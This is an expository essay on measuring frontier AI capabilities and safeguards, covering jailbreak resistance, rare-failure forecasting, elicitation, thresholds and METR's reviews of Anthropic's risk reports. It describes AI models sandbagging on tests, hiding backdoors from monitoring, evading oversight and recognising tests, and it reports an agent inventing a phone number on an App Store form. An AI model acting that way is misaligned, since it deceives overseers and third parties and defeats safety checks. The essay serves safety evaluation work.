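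In programming, the problem has almost disappeared for three of the four, perhaps because developers have trained recent models heavily on long coding sessions. It remains severe elsewhere. A flaw in the test may explain part of the loss on database queries, since five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks, and such different models are unlikely to agree so closely by chance. The losses in mathematics and tool use are harder to attribute to the test. The main results leave out the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which might do better.

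Average accuracy fell by another 8 points when the simulated user proposed a change and then rejected it, even though this left the task unchanged. Gemini 3.7 Flash had lost no accuracy on code, but it fell from 99% to 44% when the user changed one requirement, such as the name of a function, halfway through.

Other tests from 2026 found smaller or less regular losses. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that look up documents before they answer. When the question arrived in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%, though the best runs again held up fairly well. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants still use the right evidence late in a long conversation. GPT-5 did so for 76 of 100 questions at all three stages tested, while the open models deteriorated much more. The weakness is still common in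 2026, but its size depends on the model and the task.

The ability usually seems intact. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a request spread over several messages as they answered the same request given all at once. This brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. Each model was its own teacher, so the training can't have supplied much new knowledge. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also attribute the lower performance in such conversations to a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of capability.

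This is consistent with the finding that models benefit from long runs with large token budgets, because in those runs the model had the whole task from the start. People who reveal a task bit by bit, or keep revising it, may get better results by writing out the complete request and starting again.

### Forecasting one bad answer in a million

A company that sells a model can't start again when something goes wrong, and its users make far more attempts than any tester. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. A test with a thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it, but a product that handles a billion requests a day would give about a thousand such answers daily. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast these rare answers from a small test.

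For each prompt, the researchers first measured the probability *p* that a single answer would show the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only success or failure. A prompt that seems not to produce the behaviour may have a *p* of one in ten thousand. Sampling enough answers to measure this takes a lot of computation, so in most of their experiments they chose a particular harmful sentence and calculated its probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word piece.

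They then sort the prompts by *p*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p* that only one prompt in *n* reaches. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the highest *p* is an estimate of *Q*(1,000), and the tenth highest of *Q*(100). They want to estimate *Q*(*n*) for an *n* much larger than the number of prompts in the test.

For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The theory suggests that if each probability is converted to a score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against ln *n*:

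*ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues find *a*, which is negative, and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores. Converting the line back into probabilities gives

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*s*)

where *C* = *e*^(*b*/*a*) and *s* = −1/*a*. In this form, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction.

Suppose the forecast uses two points instead of ten. Out of 1,000 test prompts, the most effective one produces harmful help once in 1,000 answers, so *Q*(1,000) is 10^−3. The tenth most effective does so once in 10,000 answers, so *Q*(100) is 10^−4. A tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, from −4 to −3, and the forecast multiplies it by three-quarters again for each further tenfold increase.

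| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of harmful help from the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

No prompt in the test worked more than once in a thousand tries, but the best of a million prompts of the same kind is forecast to work about once in 18 tries.

Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk from many prompts can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work. If 100,000 people each send a different prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

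They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. These errors are less serious than they sound, because the chance of one exact sentence is usually tiny, and the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points.

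The method's estimate was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts. For safety, an underestimate is the worse mistake. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for useful instructions in any wording. The method correctly predicted, three times out of four, whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

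Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times their sample size, because checking a forecast for millions of prompts would mean running millions of prompts. They think forecasts for larger numbers of prompts need only a little more extrapolation. That seems plausible if the line stays straight, but only ten points determine its slope, and an error in the slope matters more the further the line extends.

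The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble those in the test. OpenAI has tried to make its test material more representative by simulating a deployment based on its internal use of Codex, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour from that simulation. But records of past use can't represent people who study a model's refusals and change their approach after each one.

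### How long safeguards hold out

AISI employs experts to look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work for many different harmful requests, and records how long they need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts defeated the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes and the later system's in just over 7 hours. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, about the same team's work, gives similar comparisons between types of harm and between companies.

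| Comparison | Quicker to defeat | Slower to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, by type of harm | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In 2026, after six hours of work, its experts could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking for every harmful request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the fix, the news site The Decoder reported.

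These attacks are strong evidence that the models had an ability their safeguards were blocking. According to AISI, the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If the models had lacked the knowledge, they would have complied but answered incorrectly.

Davies calls time a rough measure of a defence's strength, and it could mislead in either direction. Attackers have been learning too, so a defence that took them seven hours to break in 2025 is probably stronger than one that took seven hours two years earlier. Novices would need far longer. But only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours, because anyone who learns the method can reuse it until the company blocks it. The 10-minute result was quick because the experts already knew of a public attack that worked. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot block any attack,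 and AISI found that the safeguards on such models can be broken very quickly.

A newer comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measures the cost in dollars of overcoming a model's safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to get four models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, under identical conditions. It succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though attempts outside this test might still succeed.

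### Why resistance has its own ranking

An ordinary benchmark ranking is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a science exam, with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Davies describes the same data as showing a slight positive trend. Both AISI and Davies think that resistance depends mainly on how much a company invests in its defences, and a company can train a model that excels at science while spending little on filters. Investing in defences may even lower a model's benchmark scores, as happened with Fable 5.

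Averages also hide the weaknesses that attackers look for. Suppose model A gives harmful help once in 1,000 answers, whatever the prompt. Model B gives it only on one prompt in 10,000, but does so nine times out of ten on that prompt. On randomly chosen prompts, A's failure rate is 0.1% and B's is 0.009%, so B looks about eleven times safer. A test with 1,000 random prompts would miss B's weak spot 90% of the time. But an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly with a 90% chance of success, whereas an attacker facing A needs about 700 tries each time for a 50% chance of getting harmful help.

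Rankings can also shift under much gentler pressure, such as a longer conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks models for unwanted habits such as flattery. Its rankings for the first reply and for longer conversations had a correlation of 0.73 across 15 models, so the order stayed mostly the same, but Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17.0 points on the opening question but by only 8.8 points two questions later. The later questions may have been harder, but a buyer who had seen only the first scores would have expected a much bigger difference in a real consultation.

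A model's ranking for resistance to attack also depends on which requests the tester includes. Attackers needed about five hours to defeat the model in Davies's comparison on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harms, so it could rank near the top or the bottom.

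## Which measure should a safety decision rest on?

Before releasing a new model, a leading AI company tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, and compares the results with a capability threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, protect the weights better or delay the release. A result below the threshold is reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and had comparable tools, skill and money.

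A leaderboard score doesn't meet that condition. The most useful measure for a safety decision is the best performance that the people the decision is meant to guard against could get from the model, or that the model could reach by itself if it might act against its makers' wishes. The best score from unlimited effort doesn't help, since unlimited effort would give every model full marks.

### Thresholds and threat models

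A **threat model** describes who might cause harm with a model, by what route and with what resources. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, contains a simple one, in which a model has reached "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

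Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean helping novices to make a weapon. According to Redwood Research, evaluators instead choose a measure of harm, build a safer task that calls for similar skills, get the model's best performance on it, and estimate from that how much harm the model could do. For biology, the safer task might be finding mistakes in harmless laboratory instructions.

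The notation for maximal capability shows what the testers' effort has to achieve. Let *L*_A be the limits on the attackers' money, time, skill and data, and *L*_T the limits on the testers'. If the testers could use every set-up that is open to the attackers, then

*C*(*m*, *T*, *L*_A) ≤ *C*(*m*, *T*, *L*_T)

The attackers' best possible score is then no higher than the testers'. But testers know only the best score they found, so they also need to have searched well enough to come close to their best possible score.

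Many company thresholds are too vague for anyone to check whether a model has crossed them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that they often don't say whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A model that can't help a beginner break into a well-defended network might save an expert weeks of work, so it could be below the threshold for the beginner and above it for the expert.

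Most company frameworks also measure how much risk a new model adds compared with existing AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each release adds three points to a dangerous-capability score, each increase may seem small, but ten releases add thirty points.

### What people could do and what the model could do

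Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model, for instance by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerous the model itself might be if something in real use triggered behaviour that never appeared in testing. In both cases the developer replaces the untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

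When the adversary is human, the developer can compare the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, a lone terrorist probably can't either. Both sides can use new techniques from public research, so the red team should keep its advantage. This reasoning doesn't cover a hostile government, and Redwood doubts that any company could assemble a red team that could stand in for the whole machine learning research community.

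When the adversary is the model itself, testers don't have to put in more effort than an outside attacker would. Suppose a company wants to know how many backdoors (hidden flaws that let an intruder in) a model could slip into its code. Testers can give the model programming tasks, instruct it to plant backdoors without alerting the company's monitoring system, and use the results to estimate how many would get through in real use. This test treats the model as hostile whether or not it is, so the estimate doesn't depend on the model's propensity to plant backdoors.

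It does depend on the model doing its best in the test, which sandbagging would prevent. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with every request. Redwood expects this training to remove a general reluctance to do harm, as long as it includes some dangerous requests. It might not stop a model from sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks.

A company that tests how people use a model therefore learns little about what the model might do by itself. For example, a hundred contractors might fail to make a model give them instructions for building a weapon, even though the model could still hide a backdoor from its developer.

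### A threshold and a token budget

Even with a clear threat model, the testers' token budget can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 40% on a set of hacking tasks. A model scores 28% with 1 million tokens per task, and gains 9 points for every tenfold increase in the budget *b*:

*S*(*b*) = 28 + 9 · log₁₀(*b* / 1 million)

The model has to gain 12 points to reach the 40% threshold. It gains 9 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, so it needs 12/9, or about 1.33, tenfold increases. 10^(12/9) is about 22, so the model reaches the threshold at about 22 million tokens. The table uses an imaginary price of $2 per million tokens.

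| Tokens per task | Score | Cost per task | Cost after a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% | $2 | $0.20 |
| 10 million | 37% | $20 | $2 |
| 22 million | 40% | $44 | $4.40 |
| 100 million | 46% | $200 | $20 |

A company that tested a model with only 1 million tokens would report a score 12 points below the threshold, although anyone willing to spend $44 per task could get the model above it. Budgets of this size are realistic. AISI says a reliable estimate for difficult tasks may need tens of millions of tokens per attempt, with several repeats.

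If prices fall tenfold, $2 buys 10 million tokens and the same weights score 37%, up 9 points. If prices fell tenfold every year, $2 would be enough to cross the threshold after about 16 months. A release decision that depends on the attacker's budget therefore needs a date by which the company will review it. Cheaper tokens help testers too, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the cost of running evaluations is falling.

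The crossing point is also much less exact than it looks. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is about as much as a tenfold increase in budget adds to the score. The model might therefore cross the threshold anywhere from 2 million to 200 million tokens. An attacker who finds a scaffold that adds five points would need only about 6 million tokens to cross it.

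### Training a model to do its worst

The most thorough published attempt to measure what attackers could achieve concerns gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released publicly in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should therefore cover a reasonable range of ways malicious people could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the role of attackers before the release. They assumed an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. These assumptions define the limits *L*_A much more precisely than most company thresholds do.

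The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They then trained it for biology with a web browser and specialised data. In an early experiment, the model was furthest behind human experts in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

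On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it did better than human experts. The zero described the safeguards correctly, but it would have been useless as an upper limit on what someone could do with the weights. The model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even with training data made for that task.

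Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability in both fields. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High too, and the company released the model.

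The test is strong evidence about the adversary the researchers described, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It probably overestimated what novices could do, because some of the data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the weights stay available while training methods improve beyond those the test could use in 2025.

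The comparisons also have weaknesses. The researchers didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what attackers could do with those models. That makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward than it was, which errs on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below the threshold. If OpenAI missed an ability in o3, the comparison would be misleading too.

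### What laws and company policies require

Other developers have less freedom to choose how hard they test than they had in 2025, at least in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for such models in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to minimise the risk that testing misses a model's abilities, and to elicit those abilities as well as the relevant attackers realistically could. A low score is reassuring only if the testing met a similar standard.

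The training threshold is a cruder tool, because more computing at the time of use can make up for less in training. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much in use to reach the same score. A model well below the legal threshold could therefore match one above it if the user can pay for the extra tokens. Models trained with more computing still score higher at any given budget, but a training threshold is better for deciding which models need a thorough test than which ones are safe.

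Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. How much a threshold matters depends on what the company has to do when a model crosses it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises the third version of Anthropic's policy for dropping the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

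Flexibility has some value, because a company that fixed its tests in 2024 would have chosen budgets far too small for today's models. But Calvin's point about internal use is still serious, because a test just before release comes too late for some of the risks from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training a powerful misaligned system and using it internally could lead to a loss of control before release.

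### The case for finding a model's best performance

The main argument for open-world evaluations is that they can show early what a model can do at its best, which gives companies and governments time to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and common. These evaluations give an AI agent one long, messy task in the real world and let a person help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. On an ordinary benchmark, an agent may fail because it can't get past a website's check for human users, and its score would be the same as if it lacked the skill being tested.

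*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* reports its project's first test of this kind, in which an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. That meant signing the software, producing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where some credentials were. It also invented a phone number for the review form. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published the result, because agents might soon be able to submit spam apps in large numbers.

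Such tests are expensive. The app cost about $1,000, and an earlier experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, cost about $20,000. Nobody can afford to repeat that hundreds of times, but testers need that many runs only to estimate average performance. A single success is enough to show that an agent can do the task. Most of the money spent on the app was also wasted, since about $975 went on checking whether Apple had finished its review and only $25 on development. The cost is a bigger problem when the agent fails, because a single failure, even in a $20,000 test, doesn't show that the agent can't do the task.

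The human helper may also make the result unrealistic, depending on the kind of help given. Anyone could have told the agent where its credentials were, so that intervention hardly weakens the result. If an expert had corrected the app's design, the success would be much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with the same agent. The researchers recommend documenting every intervention, which lets readers compare the help with what the people in a threat model could supply.

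A best-case result can also overstate the risk. An agent that succeeds once may succeed only one time in a hundred, and a government that reacts to the single success may restrict a useful product for little benefit. One remedy is to publish the success rate over many attempts, or per dollar spent, next to the best result. If a skilled team with a large budget finds nothing dangerous, that result covers weaker attackers too. If the team does find something, the testers should try again with a weaker attacker's limits before anyone decides on restrictions, because the first result doesn't show that such an attacker could do the same.

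Most buyers have little use for any of this, because they want to know how a model will perform in ordinary use. Open-world evaluations can't tell them which model to choose either, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. Buyers' needs are a good reason to publish typical performance separately, but not to base safety decisions on it. Koyejo attributes much of the confusion about benchmarks to people producing numbers for one purpose and then using them for another without checking that they suit it.

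### When tests give only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart object to relying on tests as the main way of keeping AI safe, because tests can't set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. They make an exception, in principle, for misuse of existing models. If testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and still find none, it is reasonable to assume attackers won't either.

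Barnett and Thiergart doubt that today's tests meet this condition. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions of the model that attackers don't have, such as one without safety training, but this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. Testers can probably outdo amateurs. They may not be able to outdo a government, and because its abilities are secret, they can't find out how much effort that would take. Barnett and Thiergart add that a capable government may not need a model that is weaker than its own experts, unless the model makes attacks much cheaper or possible on a much larger scale.

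Companies have tried to allow for the uncertainty with a safety buffer. They test for "precursor" abilities, easier skills expected to appear before the dangerous ones, and strengthen their safeguards when a model shows them. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this could fail if the gap between the easier skill and the dangerous one is so small that a model gains both between two tests, or if the same improvement produces both at once.

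Redwood Research is more optimistic about imperfect tests, provided that developers leave a margin for the ability they have failed to draw out. In the hacking example, a six-point margin would require the company to act when the score reached 34%, at about 4.6 million tokens instead of 22 million. Redwood also suggests repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, so that each round has to cover only a short period in which little changes. The company can then tighten its safeguards if a new method makes the model more dangerous.

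Adding a safety margin and repeating the tests both help, but the score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can also set the margin too small. A six-point margin would not have covered the 66 points that one scaffold added to GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory bugs. Margins are more convincing when testers base them on the largest gains that other teams have recently achieved with similar models. Repeated testing works well only while the company keeps the weights on its own servers, because it cannot withdraw a model after releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

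Barnett and Thiergart's objection is even stronger for risks from the model itself. Training can bring out an ability that people know how to demonstrate, but nobody can write demonstrations of a type of attack that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show the latest point at which a company must act, but that it is a mistake to wait for tests to reveal a problem.

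### Models that improve beyond their training budget

Choosing a margin is harder if extra tokens keep helping long after testers would expect them to stop. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models behave this way. During reinforcement learning, a model uses a certain amount of computing on each task. Early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, apparently improved little or not at all when they used more than that after training. Tillman's evidence suggests that companies began to overcome this limit only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He calls the new behaviour "compute extrapolation".

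He defines compute extrapolation in terms of *N*, an amount of computing per task chosen so that tasks using more than *N* account for at most 1% of all training computing. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps rising when it uses more than *N* on a task. The 1% allowance stops one enormous training task from changing the result.

Two numbers describe how far the improvement goes. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope, *p*, compares the gains beyond *N* with the gains that the earlier curve, *f*, would have predicted:

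*S*(*b*) = *f*(*N*) + *p* · (*f*(*b*) − *f*(*N*))

The curve continues as before with a slope of 1 and goes flat with a slope of 0. Suppose *N* is 1 million tokens for the model that scores 28% on the hacking tasks.

| Slope beyond 1 million tokens | Ceiling | When the model reaches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | about 22 million tokens |
| 1 | 20 times *N* | never (it stops at 39.7%) |
| 0.5 | none | about 460 million tokens |
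| 0 | – | never |

All four models would have the same curve up to 1 million tokens, so a tester who stopped there could not tell them apart. Outsiders usually don't know *N* either, because companies don't publish how much computing each training task used. Tillman thinks many models may have no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times *N*. He expects gains to come more easily in fields where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking.

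This gives attackers an advantage over testers. A thousand times *N* would be a billion tokens, or $2,000 per task at the imaginary price. An attacker with one target pays that once, but a company that runs a hundred tasks five times each pays a million dollars. Testers can spend less by running only a few of the hardest tasks at very large budgets, but their results will then have a wide margin of error.

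Tillman's evidence is still indirect, and the size of the effect outside a few fields is uncertain. But the evidence is enough reason to treat a flat-looking curve from an older model as a poor guide to a new model.

### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, and its results fitted the existing trend. METR said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

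By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's scores from 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its staff. METR ran few tests of its own, and Anthropic gave it ten working days of access to do so.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's most capable models as of July 15. METR reviewed two of its sections, including one on the risk that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. However, readers can't check most of the reasoning.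 In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

The other section concerns misalignment, the risk that a model would itself act harmfully against its developer's intentions. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Much of the rest of its argument depends on this claim, because if models can't hide misbehaviour, finding little of it is good evidence that they rarely misbehave. The limitations Anthropic lists include that covert capabilities may be stronger, and that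 models may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Mowshowitz notes that the reviewers questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

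Someone who doubts Anthropic's methods can reasonably accept its conclusion only if something else supports it. The best support is probably that the models' abilities are still limited. Causing a catastrophe unnoticed would take many difficult steps, and METR had seen Mythos 5 make mistakes on hard tasks. But METR's 38 tasks had failed to show where the model's limits lie, and this argument will weaken as models improve. Better safeguards could keep the risk low even for a more capable model, while developers relying on limited capability would have to show it again for each release.
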